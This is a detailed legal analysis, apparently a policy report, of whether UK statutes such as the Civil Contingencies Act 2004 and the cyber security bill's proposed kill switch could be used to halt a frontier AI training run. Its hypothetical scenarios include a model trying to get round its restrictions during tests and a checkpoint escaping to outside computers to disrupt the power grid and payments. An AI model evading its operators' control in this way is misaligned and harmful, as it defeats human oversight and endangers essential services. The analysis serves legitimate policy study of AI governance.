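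The clause mentioned training in one place, which would have required the regulations to set requirements for data centres used for "the training, deployment or operation" of AI. These included shutdown equipment, a secure line to the minister and regular emergency exercises. Failing to meet them would have been a crime. The regulations could have let officials close premises and turn systems off if they reasonably believed that someone was committing the offence or was about to. A site used only for training might therefore have had to install shutdown equipment that the minister could seldom lawfully use.

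Sobel evidently wanted more than this. In a debate on 2 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he presented the kill switch as a response both to AI-driven cyber attacks and to the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* highlights the clause's description of superintelligence, which could have been the first in any law. But that description was in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of emergencies, not in the power to shut anything down.

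### For and against the switch

The sponsors argued that the government should be able to turn off a dangerous system and currently cannot. Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, argued in the Commons on 16 June that installing the switches would cost very little compared with the losses from a major cyber attack. She also pointed to safeguards under which the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, and the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation.

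Ward's point about cost covers the equipment but not its use. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the speech in which Sobel himself quoted the government's view that data centres "underpin almost all economic activity and innovation". Shutting down a shared data centre could interrupt the services the bill is meant to protect. The option of stopping a single AI system would help only if the operator could separate that system from the rest.

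The minister replied that the direction power already allowed the government to respond, and he encouraged Sobel and Ward to work with the government on ways to reduce the risks. He was right about a dangerous model in use inside a regulated organisation. His answer is incomplete for a training run, because use of the power there depends on whether there is a compromise, but NC12 would not have filled that gap either. MPs never voted on NC12. They voted down three other proposals that day, on digital sovereignty, a register of hostile states and the sharing of information with foreign authorities, according to Valerie Vaz MP's summary of the debate. The bill then passed its third reading without a vote.

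*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the idea returned in the Lords in early September, when peers called for emergency powers, including a kill switch, to shut down dangerous AI systems and protect national security. The objection in the headline is that Britain would still rely on foreign technology. Shutting down a data centre in Slough would not stop a model that runs in America, and a country that depends on such a model may worry as much about losing it as about being attacked by it.

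### The government's clause on AI agents

Ministers then moved some way towards the peers' position, though not towards a shutdown power. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government would look at using the bill to protect essential services from new AI risks. The Cabinet Office said these risks included loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight. It also promised work on identifying and reporting near misses, and on responding to a major incident involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to MPs on the same day, Narayan (2026) argued that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology.

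He told those companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he did not tell them to stop training it.

The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it on the 26th. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that regulations and a consultation with industry will follow. The clause provides for inspections, tests and penalties, but leaves important definitions to the regulations. The government has said that it is not creating a general regime for AI. Any such regime would belong in the separate AI bill, which the government has repeatedly delayed.

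Inspection is the most useful part for a training run. An inspector with a right to test the latest checkpoint could find out what the model can do, which developers don't have to report under the export or investment laws. The results might also provide the evidence of a threat that a direction requires. Whether inspectors can do this depends on regulations that ministers have yet to write. If the regulations cover only systems that essential services already use, a model in training will be outside the clause until somebody deploys it, much as it was outside NC12.

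Smith argues that the clause would give the government very broad discretion over AI companies anywhere in the world, and complains that ministers tabled it quietly. The worry about discretion is reasonable, because broad definitions would have that effect. Parliament has agreed to the outline of a power without defining its most important terms, and MPs will normally be unable to amend the regulations that define them. The worry about foreign companies may be overstated, because a British inspector cannot enter a laboratory in California. The pressure on those companies would more likely be commercial, since a developer would have to accept tests if it wanted hospitals and power companies in the UK as customers.

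Ordering a halt to training would still go much further than requiring tests. A minister might try to write such a power into the regulations, perhaps as a duty to pause training when a test shows that a model can escape its operators' control. The government could argue that this serves the clause's stated aim of preventing incidents. A developer would answer that Parliament approved inspections and tests after ministers assured it that they were not regulating AI in general, and that a power to halt an entire industry's work needs clearer wording. The developer would probably win, unless the final Act expressly allowed ministers to require a pause.

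## Whether a training run could count as an emergency in law

The export powers require a transfer, the investment powers require a change of control, and the cyber security powers require a compromised computer system. The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* requires none of these. Part 2 of the Act lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that can take effect before Parliament votes on them. Such regulations could in principle forbid a company to train a model. But the government must first be satisfied that there is an emergency as the Act defines one, that regulations are necessary, and that the need for them is urgent.

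### Three kinds of emergency

Section 19 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* recognises three kinds of emergency for Part 2:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom or in one of its parts or regions
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom.

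Under the Act, an event threatens human welfare only if it involves, causes or may cause loss of life, illness or injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to transport, communications, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The listed harms to the environment are biological, chemical or radioactive contamination, and the disruption or destruction of plant or animal life.

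Most of the disasters people fear from AI would fit the list of harms that count as an emergency. A model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen could cause illness and death, which are on the list. A minister would not also need to show a threat to a computer network, as they would under the cyber security bill. Mass unemployment is harder to fit. A government lawyer could argue that it may cause homelessness, but that would probably take months or years, and the need for regulations must be urgent. Election manipulation is not on the list. Neither is losing control of an AI system, which counts only if it may lead to a listed harm.

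Ministers can extend the welfare list only to cover disruption of another supply, system, facility or service, and both Houses must first approve a draft. They could add disruption of cloud computing, for example, but not the development of dangerous AI.

A listed harm counts only if the damage is serious. Part 1 defines an emergency in almost the same way, but it refers to damage in "a place" in the United Kingdom, while Part 2 refers to the whole country or a part or region of it. The difference suggests that a blackout in one small town would be an emergency for the local council's plans but not under Part 2. The event can happen anywhere in the world, so a model running in Virginia could create a British emergency if it threatened the British power supply.

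### "Threatens" and "about to occur"

Section 21 requires that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. The emergency is the event or situation that threatens damage, so it can begin before any damage is done. A cracked dam, for example, is an emergency before it floods the valley. The government could argue that a dangerous training run is a threatening situation in the same way. If so, the emergency is "occurring" from the first day of the run, and the minister would not have to show that a disaster is close.

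A developer would reply that nuclear power stations and high-security virus laboratories may also cause loss of life, and they operate every day. If the possibility of a disaster were enough, Britain would be in a permanent state of emergency. Unlike a sound dam, a cracked one already has something wrong with it, and the developer would say that nothing has gone wrong with its run.

The government could answer that the other conditions prevent this absurd result, since nobody urgently needs regulations to deal with a power station that is working properly. That is reasonable, but the government would still have to explain why this training run urgently needs new regulations. No court has had to choose between these readings of Part 2, because no government has used it. The developer's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "threatens", though how much has to go wrong will depend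 on the size of the possible harm.

### A run that experts consider risky

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, day 29 of the run, 40 well-known researchers publish a letter. They estimate a one in ten chance that the finished model will be able to design a pandemic virus. Nobody has found any such ability in the checkpoints so far.

The government's best argument is that a harm this large is a threat even at a low probability. The Act sets no minimum probability, and most people would call a one in ten chance of a pandemic a threat. But the probability in the letter is the chance that the model will have the ability, and somebody would still have to use it. The developer could also argue that 71 days of training remain, and that testers could examine a later checkpoint before the model is finished. If the government can safely wait for those results, it does not urgently need regulations on day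 29.

It could reply that waiting is unsafe because developers' tests may miss an ability, or because the model may acquire it suddenly between tests. Either might be true, but the minister would need evidence that it was true of this run, and other experts would probably disagree with the 40.

General warnings would help even less. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) reports that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, believes AI is "supercharging" risks from cyber attacks to biological weapons. That is a good reason to pass a law on frontier AI, but it does little to show that one company's current training run is an emergency, because it applies to every frontier developer and will probably still apply next year. On these facts the minister would probably not meet the conditions.

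### A model that has shown dangerous abilities in tests

The position changes if testers have found a dangerous ability. Suppose the AI Security Institute examines a checkpoint on 1 April, day 60, and finds that it can take over electricity companies' control systems. The minister now has evidence of this ability, and disruption of the energy supply is on the list. The remaining dispute is how close the model is to causing that disruption.

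A checkpoint on an isolated cluster, with good security and no planned release, is dangerous in roughly the way that a virus in a locked freezer is dangerous. The developer would say that it has found a problem and contained it, which is the purpose of testing. The government would have a much better case if:

- the developer intended to release the model within days
- the checkpoint already had access to the internet
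- the model had tried to get round its restrictions during the tests
- the developer's security was so poor that somebody would probably steal the weights.

If one of these facts is present, the minister could plausibly say that the situation threatens serious damage and that an emergency is occurring or about to occur. Without any of them, the case is weak. It could still succeed, because "may cause" is a low threshold and a long blackout would kill people.

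Even then, the minister must show that the specific regulations are necessary. If the danger comes from the planned release, a ban on releasing the model would deal with it and training could continue. An order to stop training would be justified only if the danger continued or grew during training. The clearest example would be attempts by the model to escape its restrictions, since a more capable version might succeed.

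### A model that is already disrupting power or payments

In the third situation, a model has copied itself to computers that its developer does not control and is interfering with the electricity grid or with payments between banks. This easily meets the definition, because energy and money are both on the list, the emergency is already occurring, and it does not matter whether the copies are running abroad. The only real doubt would be about scale, since an afternoon without card payments in one city might not count as serious damage to human welfare in a region.

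It is less obvious that the government could use this emergency to stop a training run. Regulations must prevent, control or mitigate "an aspect or effect of the emergency", and switching off the developer's cluster would not affect copies that have already left it. The minister would need to explain how stopping the run would help deal with the escape. For example, the escaped copies might be using the cluster or be able to collect improved weights from it, or the run might be producing a stronger model by the same method when nobody yet knows why the first one escaped. Switching off the cluster could also hinder the response, because the developer's engineers might be the people best able to explain how the model behaves, and they may need the cluster to study it.

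A ban on every frontier training run in Britain would be harder to defend, because the other developers' models would not have escaped. The government could argue that they might, since those developers use similar methods. The minister would then be relying on something close to the experts' letter in the first situation, plus one actual escape. That escape would strengthen the case considerably, particularly in the first few days, when nobody knew the cause.

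### Weights stolen by a hostile state

The theft of a frontier model by a hostile state fits the Act badly, although it sounds like the most obvious national security emergency of the four, because the national security limb covers only war and terrorism. War includes armed conflict, but spying alone is not armed conflict. Terrorism has the same meaning as in the Terrorism Act 2000, which includes action designed to seriously disrupt an electronic system. The action must also be intended to influence a government or intimidate the public, and to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and a spy who copies a file in secret is not trying to intimidate anyone.

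The government would therefore have to argue that the theft threatened serious damage to human welfare, which would depend on what the stolen model could do. If tests had shown that the model could shut down a power grid, and the state that stole it had attacked British infrastructure before, the theft could plausibly threaten such damage. It could not if the weights were merely valuable, because the developer would have lost only a commercial advantage and copying a file does not damage the original.

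Stopping the run would not recover the stolen weights. A stop order would make sense if intruders still inside the network could take each new checkpoint as the developer saved it. Disconnecting the cluster might prevent that, and the minister would then struggle to show that halting training was also necessary. If Britain were already in an armed conflict with the state concerned, the theft might be part of a war that threatened the country's security, in which case the minister could use the third limb.

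### When existing law is good enough

The requirement that regulations be necessary also makes the minister consider other statutes first. Section 21 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* deals with regulations that would repeat an existing law, and with regulations containing a rule that the government could make under another Act. Such regulations still count as necessary if:

- relying on the existing law would risk serious delay
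- finding out whether the existing law applies would risk serious delay
- the existing law "might be insufficiently effective".

Serious delay means delay that might cause serious damage or seriously obstruct efforts to prevent or control it. In a fast-moving crisis, a delay of hours could qualify.

Lawyers disagree about how far existing powers prevent ministers from using the Act. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) says that ministers cannot use it if equivalent powers exist elsewhere and can be relied on without serious delay. Two former Supreme Court judges, Baroness Hale and Lord Sumption, had told the committee that the provision could be a barrier. Moosavian, Walker and Blick (2021), in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, argue that the committee overstated the restriction, because the minister may also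 consider whether the other powers would be effective enough. The Act's wording supports their view because overlapping regulations are necessary "if, in particular" one of the three grounds applies, which leaves room for other grounds, and the words "might be" set a low standard. Still, the provision must have some effect, and a minister who ignored a suitable power that was ready to use would be taking a risk.

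Gaps and doubts in the other statutes help the minister argue for using emergency powers against a training run. In case 1, where a British company trains on its own cluster, the export and investment laws normally give the minister no equivalent power to try first.

In case 2, a control order might not stop a run already under way in America, so the minister could fairly call the order insufficiently effective.

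The condition matters most in case 3, where a foreign company rents a British data centre, because the minister would have to explain why an interim order under the investment law was not enough. The minister could argue that an interim order would be risky because no court has decided whether renting a cluster is a trigger event, and the government could not get a ruling without serious delay. If the cyber direction power comes into force, the minister would have to consider that too, mainly in cases 1 and 3.

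### Cutting off electricity or personal data

To conserve energy, the Secretary of State can make orders under the Energy Act 1976 that regulate or prohibit the use of electricity. If the government formally declares an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies, ministers gain wider powers, including the power to give directions to particular businesses. An order that sharply cut a data centre's electricity use would stop any training run inside it.

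But these powers are for managing energy. If an escaped model had damaged the grid and hospitals were short of electricity, the minister could lawfully restrict large data centres, which would stop any training runs inside them. The minister could not use the same order to stop a computation for being dangerous. A developer would challenge that as the use of a power for the wrong purpose, and would probably win if the grid had plenty of electricity.

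Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the data protection regulator can give an enforcement notice to an organisation that is breaking data protection law. The notice can ban the organisation from processing some or all personal data. Text collected from the internet contains many names and other personal details, so a broad ban could halt a training run that uses it. In an urgent case the regulator can demand compliance after 24 hours. There is some evidence that developers take the regulator seriously. In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train AI on posts by British Facebook and Instagram users after the regulator raised concerns, though it resumed them that September.

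A notice would still be a poor way to stop a dangerous model. The regulator is independent, so a minister cannot order it to issue one. The regulator can act only on a breach of data protection law, and the notice may require only what is appropriate to remedy that breach. A developer could remove the personal data and continue training from a checkpoint, even if its model was very good at designing pathogens.

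Neither power would normally prevent the government from using the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. A minister must consider what rules the government could make under another Act, and the government could not lawfully ban dangerous training under either power.

### Why ministers did not use the Act against Covid-19

The government has never made emergency regulations under Part 2, according to the Cabinet Office's July 2026 request for views, *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027*. It probably came closest in March 2020, when Covid-19 plainly threatened loss of life, illness and disruption to health services. Ministers instead took the Coronavirus Act 2020 through Parliament in three sitting days, and imposed the lockdowns in England mainly through regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984.

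Ministers gave several reasons for not using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 during the Covid-19 pandemic. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, said on 19 March 2020 that the government had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency. The following month Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, told MPs that the Act was for a "bolt from the blue" and not for a developing threat. In November the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, said that the Act could be used only if no other law gave the necessary powers, and that the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 already allowed the restrictions. Lord Bethell, a health minister, later told the Lords committee that using the 2004 Act would have carried a severe risk of a successful legal challenge.

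Moosavian and colleagues reject the argument about timing. They find no rule in the Act against foreseeable emergencies, and ask why Part 1 would require so much planning if only unpredictable events could qualify. They are right about the text, because if an emergency is "about to occur", somebody must have foreseen it. They also say no minister claimed that the existing-law provision blocked use of the Act, but Johnson's statement, which they quote, comes very close to that.

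Parliamentary committees were also critical, though less so. The House of Lords Constitution Committee accepted that the Act would not have been a "panacea", partly because it gives ministers much broader powers than the 1984 Act and they would have had to remake regulations every 30 days. But it found that using the Act at the outset, even temporarily, could have improved Parliament's oversight. Another committee was not convinced that ministers were unable to use the Act, and thought it could have been a "stop-gap" while MPs examined the Coronavirus Bill properly.

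Others thought that the government had chosen the better kind of law, if not always the best procedure. Professor Jeff King told Parliament in evidence that renewing such wide-ranging measures every month would have been untenable. The Bingham Centre, which studies the rule of law, rejected the idea that the 2004 Act would generally suit public health emergencies. Both objections are mainly about a long crisis that affects the whole population. They apply less to using the Act to ban one company's training run, because the ban might be needed for only a few weeks.

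If the government had known about a training run since the autumn and declared it an emergency in March, the developer could cite in its favour what Rees-Mogg and Gove said about the 2020 decision. A court would not have to follow them, because ministers' opinions do not change what an Act means, and their reading was weak anyway.

Johnson's argument would help the developer less, because AI has no equivalent of the 1984 Act. The Cabinet Office explains that governments usually prefer emergency laws written for a particular sector, such as energy or water, because Parliament has already examined them and the people who must use or obey them know what they contain. But ministers would fear losing in court more over a training run than they did over Covid-19, because the virus was already killing people, while in the first two AI situations nobody has yet been hurt.

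A minister who wanted to stop the hypothetical run would almost certainly have to meet the present conditions for emergency regulations. The government may change them, but that would take a new Act of Parliament. The public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended reviewing whether the current Act could serve as a temporary framework until Parliament passes a more specific law, and the UK Government agreed to do so. The request for views, which closed on 4 October 2026, included a question on whether the conditions were still appropriate. The review is due before Parliament by March 2027, when the run would be in its second month.

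## What emergency regulations could order, and for how long

Suppose that on 1 March 2027, day 29 of the run, a checkpoint has got round its restrictions and begun interfering with a power company's network. If the government can show that this is legally an emergency, the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* gives the government much wider power than the export, investment or cyber security laws do. Under section 22, emergency regulations may contain anything that an Act of Parliament could, if the person making them is satisfied that it is appropriate for dealing with the emergency, so they can forbid the computation itself. The Act places tighter limits on how long the regulations last and how severe their penalties can be.

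### Who makes the regulations

Under section 20 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the King normally makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal decision at a meeting of the Privy Council on ministers' advice. In its *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004), the Cabinet Office expected that advice to come mainly from the Home Secretary, though another minister could lead if the emergency was confined to one sector. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister, a Secretary of State or the Treasury Commissioners can make the regulations instead, but junior ministers cannot. A Secretary of State who did so would have to explain why the country couldn't wait a few hours for a Privy Council meeting. That would be easy if a model were attacking the electricity grid, but hard if it were confined to an isolated computing cluster.

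The regulations must begin with a statement in which the person making them describes the emergency and declares that the legal conditions are met and that the contents are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with the rights protected by the Human Rights Act 1998. Everything else in the regulations must deal with the emergency described, so a description that mentions only one company's model would hardly support stopping another company's run. A broader description, such as "the development of dangerous AI", would cover more runs but would look less like an emergency.

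### A regulation in outline

The table sketches a regulation to halt large training runs and checks each part against sections 22 and 23.

| What the regulation would do | Power in section 22 | Main limit in section 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Apply throughout England | Any provision an Act could make | It must name the parts of the UK or the English regions it covers |
| Forbid anyone to carry on, or knowingly allow, a training run above 50 trillion trillion operations | To prohibit "other specified activities" | The ban must be in due proportion to this emergency |
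| Let the Secretary of State exempt a run that poses no danger | To give a minister a discretion | None; an exemption makes the ban easier to defend |
| Make the data centre operator suspend the run and keep the latest checkpoint | To require a person to perform a function | Each duty must be proportionate |
| Let inspectors enter, read records and test the checkpoint | To give functions to any specified person | It may not alter criminal procedure |
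| Let officials disconnect or requisition the chips if the run continues | To requisition or confiscate property | Taking the chips must be proportionate too |
| Make disobedience and obstruction crimes | To create those offences | Trial by magistrates only, and at most three months in prison |

Naming only the South East would be a mistake, because the developer could copy its checkpoint from Slough to a cluster in Essex, which is in a different region, and continue training. If the regulations covered all of England, section 24 would require a coordinator for each of its nine regions. That requirement suits floods better than a single cluster, though nothing in the Act appears to stop one person from holding all nine posts. Extending the regulations to Scotland would mean consulting the Scottish Ministers first, unless the matter was too urgent.

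### Where to draw the line

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. Suppose the developer has 20,000 chips, each performing about 400 trillion operations a second, which is close to what Meta achieved when it trained Llama 3. Over 100 days, the chips would perform about 70 trillion trillion operations. By the morning of 1 March, they would have done only about 19 trillion trillion. If the regulation banned only runs that had already used more than 50 trillion trillion, it would not affect this one until day 73. To stop the run sooner, the regulation must also cover any run that would pass the threshold if the developer finished it.

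The developer might stop the job, reload the checkpoint and call the rest a new run, resetting the computation count to zero. So the regulation has to count the computation that went into the starting weights. It also has to define training carefully. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, so a definition limited to the adjustments would undercount it. The definition must still let testers run the frozen model to find out what it can do.

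The government may not need a threshold, because the danger in this example comes from one company's model. The regulations could name the company or let a minister give it directions, even by telephone, which would be much easier to defend as proportionate. A threshold would also catch a sister company that picks up the same project, or a rival using the same risky method, but it would stop runs that nobody has any evidence against. On these facts, a ban that names the company and extends to anyone using its code or weights looks better than a general one.

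### What the operator must do, and who checks

The data centre's operator would have to suspend the training run within, say, two hours, save the latest checkpoint and prevent anyone from copying it out of the building. Preventing copying may matter as much as the halt. When the Cabinet Office rejected a proposed AI kill switch in September 2026, it argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That objection is fair if the developer can take the checkpoint abroad and resume the next day, but much weaker if the only copies stay in England.

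The regulations can protect the operator from a customer's claim for breach of contract, because an Act of Parliament could do so.

Emergency regulations could borrow some wording from Sobel's kill switch clause, which would have made a data centre report on the incident, and take measures to prevent another, before it resumed operations. Those conditions would suit an exemption that let the developer restart. The clause's requirements for permanent shutdown equipment and regular exercises would be disproportionate in a law that lasts 30 days.

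Staff of the AI Security Institute are the obvious inspectors, and the regulations could temporarily give them the legal powers they lack. They could check fairly easily that the run has stopped by measuring the site's power use, because 20,000 chips of the kind Meta used draw about 25 megawatts at full load and much less when idle. A meter can't show whether a busy cluster is training a model or answering customers' questions, so the inspectors would also need the operator's records of which jobs are running. If data protection law prevented this, the regulations could disapply it. According to the Cabinet Office, the government's legislative drafters advised that emergency regulations could not substantively change laws of constitutional significance, but few of the rules that bind a data centre are laws of that kind.

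Emergency regulations cannot ban strikes. If the data centre's technicians were on strike, the government would need its own people to turn the machines off.

### Four sets of regulations for 100 days

Under section 26 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, counting the day the government makes them. Section 27 requires the government to lay them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days after that unless both Houses have approved them. To keep the run stopped for 100 days, from 1 March to 8 June, the government needs four sets of regulations. The approval dates below assume that the government makes and lays each set on the same day.

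| Set | Made on | Lapses at the end of | Both Houses must approve by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 March 2027 | 30 March | 7 March |
| Second (first renewal) | 31 March | 29 April | 6 April |
| Third (second renewal) | 30 April | 29 May | 6 May |
| Fourth (third renewal) | 30 May | 28 June, or earlier if it says so | 5 June |

The second set of regulations falls in the Easter recess, assumed to run from 25 March to 12 April. Section 28 would then require both Houses to meet within five days, by 4 April. The government can avoid recalling Parliament by making the second set on 23 March and holding the votes before the recess. Ready Scotland, Scottish guidance on emergencies, confirms that a renewal can come during the first 30 days or after them. The new 30 days would start at once, so the government would lose about a week, but four sets made this way could still last until 20 June.

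Both Houses can also cancel emergency regulations at any time or amend them, although they normally cannot amend a statutory instrument. They could, for example, raise the threshold or exempt universities.

If the government made only the first set of regulations, the developer could resume on 31 March and finish on 10 June, 30 days late. After a 100-day halt, it could resume on 9 June and finish on 19 August.

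### What has changed by the third renewal

The Act sets no maximum number of renewals. By their express terms, sections 26 and 27 do not prevent new regulations from being made, so a minister could in theory remake regulations that Parliament had just voted down. A court would probably treat that as an abuse of the power. Ordinarily, each new set of regulations is a new law, and whoever makes it must again be satisfied that every condition is met.

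The legal conditions are the same on 30 May as on 1 March, but they are harder to meet. The developer would argue that the need can't still be urgent, because the government has had three months to pass an Act, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in three sitting days. The government has a good answer, because the test in section 21 is whether the *need* for the rule is urgent, and it is if training would otherwise resume the next morning. But a judge is likely to find this answer less convincing each time the government uses it.

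Other laws may also have become usable. If the government had called in a deal under the investment law on 1 March, the 75 working days for examining it would be almost over, and a final order might be ready. The cyber security bill might be in force. Its clause on AI could make the emergency inspectors unnecessary, but it would probably not replace the halt. The government would have to explain why none of these laws was enough.

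The evidence will also have changed, because testers will have had 90 days to study a model that isn't changing. If they have found out how it escaped and the developer has fixed the fault, the case for a fourth set of regulations largely disappears. But if they have found that the same training method reliably produces models that escape, the case is stronger than it was in March. The cost of the halt also keeps growing, and the government has to show that it is still proportionate to the danger. At a plausible rental price of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 20,000 chips idle for 90 days costs about $86 million.

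### Fines and prison

Section 23 of the 2004 Act limits the fine for breaking emergency regulations to "level 5 on the standard scale", which was £5,000 until 2015, as the law firm Bevan Brittan (2015) explains. Section 85 of the *Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012* removed that cap in England and Wales. Since 12 March 2015, a power to create an offence with a fine of £5,000 or more has allowed a fine of any amount there. Ministers can make exceptions, but the *Fines on Summary Conviction Regulations 2015* restore limits only for certain existing offences, such as customs fraud, not for powers like this one. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, level 5 is still £5,000.

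The difference is enormous for a large run. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that xAI had spent roughly half a billion dollars on training Grok 4. Over 100 days, that is $5 million a day, so a £5,000 fine would equal the cost of about two minutes of training. An unlimited fine could in principle exceed the cost of the whole run, but magistrates take an offender's means into account, and a start-up that has spent everything on computing may have little left. A fine could well come too late to stop the run, because on 1 March the developer needs only 72 more days and may finish the model before any trial.

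Prison is a weaker threat under emergency regulations, where the maximum sentence is three months, compared with five years under the investment law and 10 under the export law. Because a company cannot go to prison, the regulations should place the duty to stop on its directors and senior engineers personally. Copying the investment law, which punishes managers who merely neglected their duties, would be riskier because section 23 allows only offences of disobedience and obstruction.

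The government could seek a heavier penalty than the three-month maximum by asking the High Court for an injunction. Disobeying one is contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, and section 22 lets the regulations give a court any jurisdiction it needs. The three-month limit applies to offences the regulations create, and contempt is a separate, much older power of the courts. This answers the objection the developer would raise, that an injunction evades the limit.

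### Taking the machines

Disconnection would matter more than any of these penalties because it works whether or not the penalties deter the developer. Officials could cut the cluster's power or, in a shared building, switch off only the developer's racks. They could also requisition the chips, which means taking temporary control of them and deciding what runs on them. This would be useful if investigators needed the cluster to study the model. Confiscating the chips permanently would be hard to justify when requisition would achieve the same result.

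The Act allows all of this "with or without compensation", but the government could not safely refuse to compensate. Under section 30, emergency regulations count as subordinate legislation for the purposes of the Human Rights Act 1998, even if they amend an Act of Parliament. A court can therefore strike them down for breaching a protected right, which it cannot do to an Act. Those rights include the protection of property, and taking property without payment is normally hard to defend. Section 23 prevents the regulations from amending the Human Rights Act to avoid this problem. Compensation would be affordable, since 20,000 chips for 30 days would cost about $29 million at the same rental price.

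Regulations that lapse after 30 days could still end a project permanently, because section 26 provides that their lapse does not affect anything already done under them. If officials lawfully deleted the checkpoint on 2 March, the developer could not demand it back on 31 March and would have to start again from an older copy or from nothing. Deletion would also destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, so the government would need a strong reason to delete the checkpoint rather than lock it away.

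### Applying it to the three cases

In case 1 the regulations could do everything the minister wants, because the British company, its directors and its cluster are all in England. If the company refused to stop, officials could disconnect the cluster the same day.

Case 3 is nearly as good, because the regulations can bind the landlord and allow officials to enter the building even if the foreign developer ignores them. But the developer may already have sent checkpoints home. If so, it would lose a rented cluster and some time when the run in Slough was halted, and it could resume training from its latest copy wherever it found enough chips.

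The British company in case 2 trains on computers in America, which British officials cannot disconnect or requisition. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, reports that the government opposed a "last-resort power" in September on the grounds that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". But the company's London engineers could turn this run off with one command. The safest regulation would order them to send that command and forbid them to supervise the run or pay for more computing, because all of those acts take place in England.

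It is less certain that regulations could forbid the company to continue the run through staff abroad. The government would argue that section 22 lets regulations do what an Act of Parliament could, including regulate what a British company does overseas. The developer would point out that the section mentions areas of sea around Britain but no foreign territory, and that section 23 requires the regulations to name the parts of the UK in which they have effect. The government could reply that the list in section 22 gives only examples, and that the regulations would take effect in England by binding a company there. No court has decided the point. If the company disobeyed, the government could fine it and prosecute its directors in England, but the chips in Virginia would keep running until somebody with access to them stopped them.

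## Court challenges, and runs moved abroad

A company that receives a stop order can ask a judge to cancel it, or try to finish the run somewhere the order does not apply. Moving the run may well be quicker.

### Getting before a judge

The company would bring a claim for judicial review, in which a High Court judge examines whether the minister acted within the law. It must normally file promptly and within three months, or within 28 days for orders under the investment law unless there are exceptional circumstances. A foreign developer can also bring a claim.

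Filing a claim does not suspend the order, so the developer would have to ask the court for interim relief. The best guide to how the court would decide is *FTDI Holding Ltd v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), a High Court case in which the Chinese-backed owner of a Scottish chip designer asked to delay a forced sale. The judges considered whether the claim raised a serious question, whether money could compensate either side for the harm, and where the balance of convenience lay, and they refused the request. They said that the court does the balancing itself, but must accept the minister's view of a security risk, and the weight he gives it, unless that view is irrational or otherwise unlawful. They added that they would have refused even if the company's case had been strong.

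Two of the judges' reasons fit a stop order less well. They expected to decide the case before the owner had to take any irrevocable step towards a sale, whereas a halt delays the developer's work from the first hour. They also thought damages would give the owner some protection, but English law gives no general right to damages for an unlawful government decision. To get them, a developer would have to prove a breach of its human rights or a recognised civil wrong. The government would argue that a pause can be undone, while nobody can reliably recall a finished model. That argument would probably succeed unless the order was plainly outside the Act.

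The FTDI case took almost eight months even though it was expedited. The owner filed on 3 December 2024, was refused interim relief on 17 January 2025 and lost the case on 25 July. If a developer filed on 2 March 2027 and its case moved at the same speed, it would get a decision on interim relief on 16 April and a final judgment on 22 October, more than five months after the run should have ended. Judges can move faster, and FTDI's owner had a first hearing within three days.

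Emergency regulations that last 30 days could easily expire before a full hearing. The businessman Simon Dolan challenged England's first Covid-19 lockdown in 2020, but ministers had repealed the lockdown regulations by the time the Court of Appeal ruled in December. The judges treated most of his case as academic, but they decided whether the public health legislation allowed a lockdown because ministers were still relying on that legislation.

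The developer might also have to challenge evidence it cannot see. In a closed hearing, its own lawyers leave the room and a security-cleared special advocate argues on its behalf. The developer would know its model better than the government does, but it might never learn how the intelligence agencies thought a hostile state would use the model.

### LetterOne and FTDI lose

The first company to challenge an order under the investment law was part of LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian businessmen. In January 2021 it bought a dormant British company for £100, renamed it Upp and began building a broadband network in the east of England. A few weeks before the purchase, an official had told the group that she "could not imagine" ministers calling in the deal for review. In December 2022 the Business Secretary ordered LetterOne to sell all of Upp, because Russia might put pressure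 on the group's ultimate owners.

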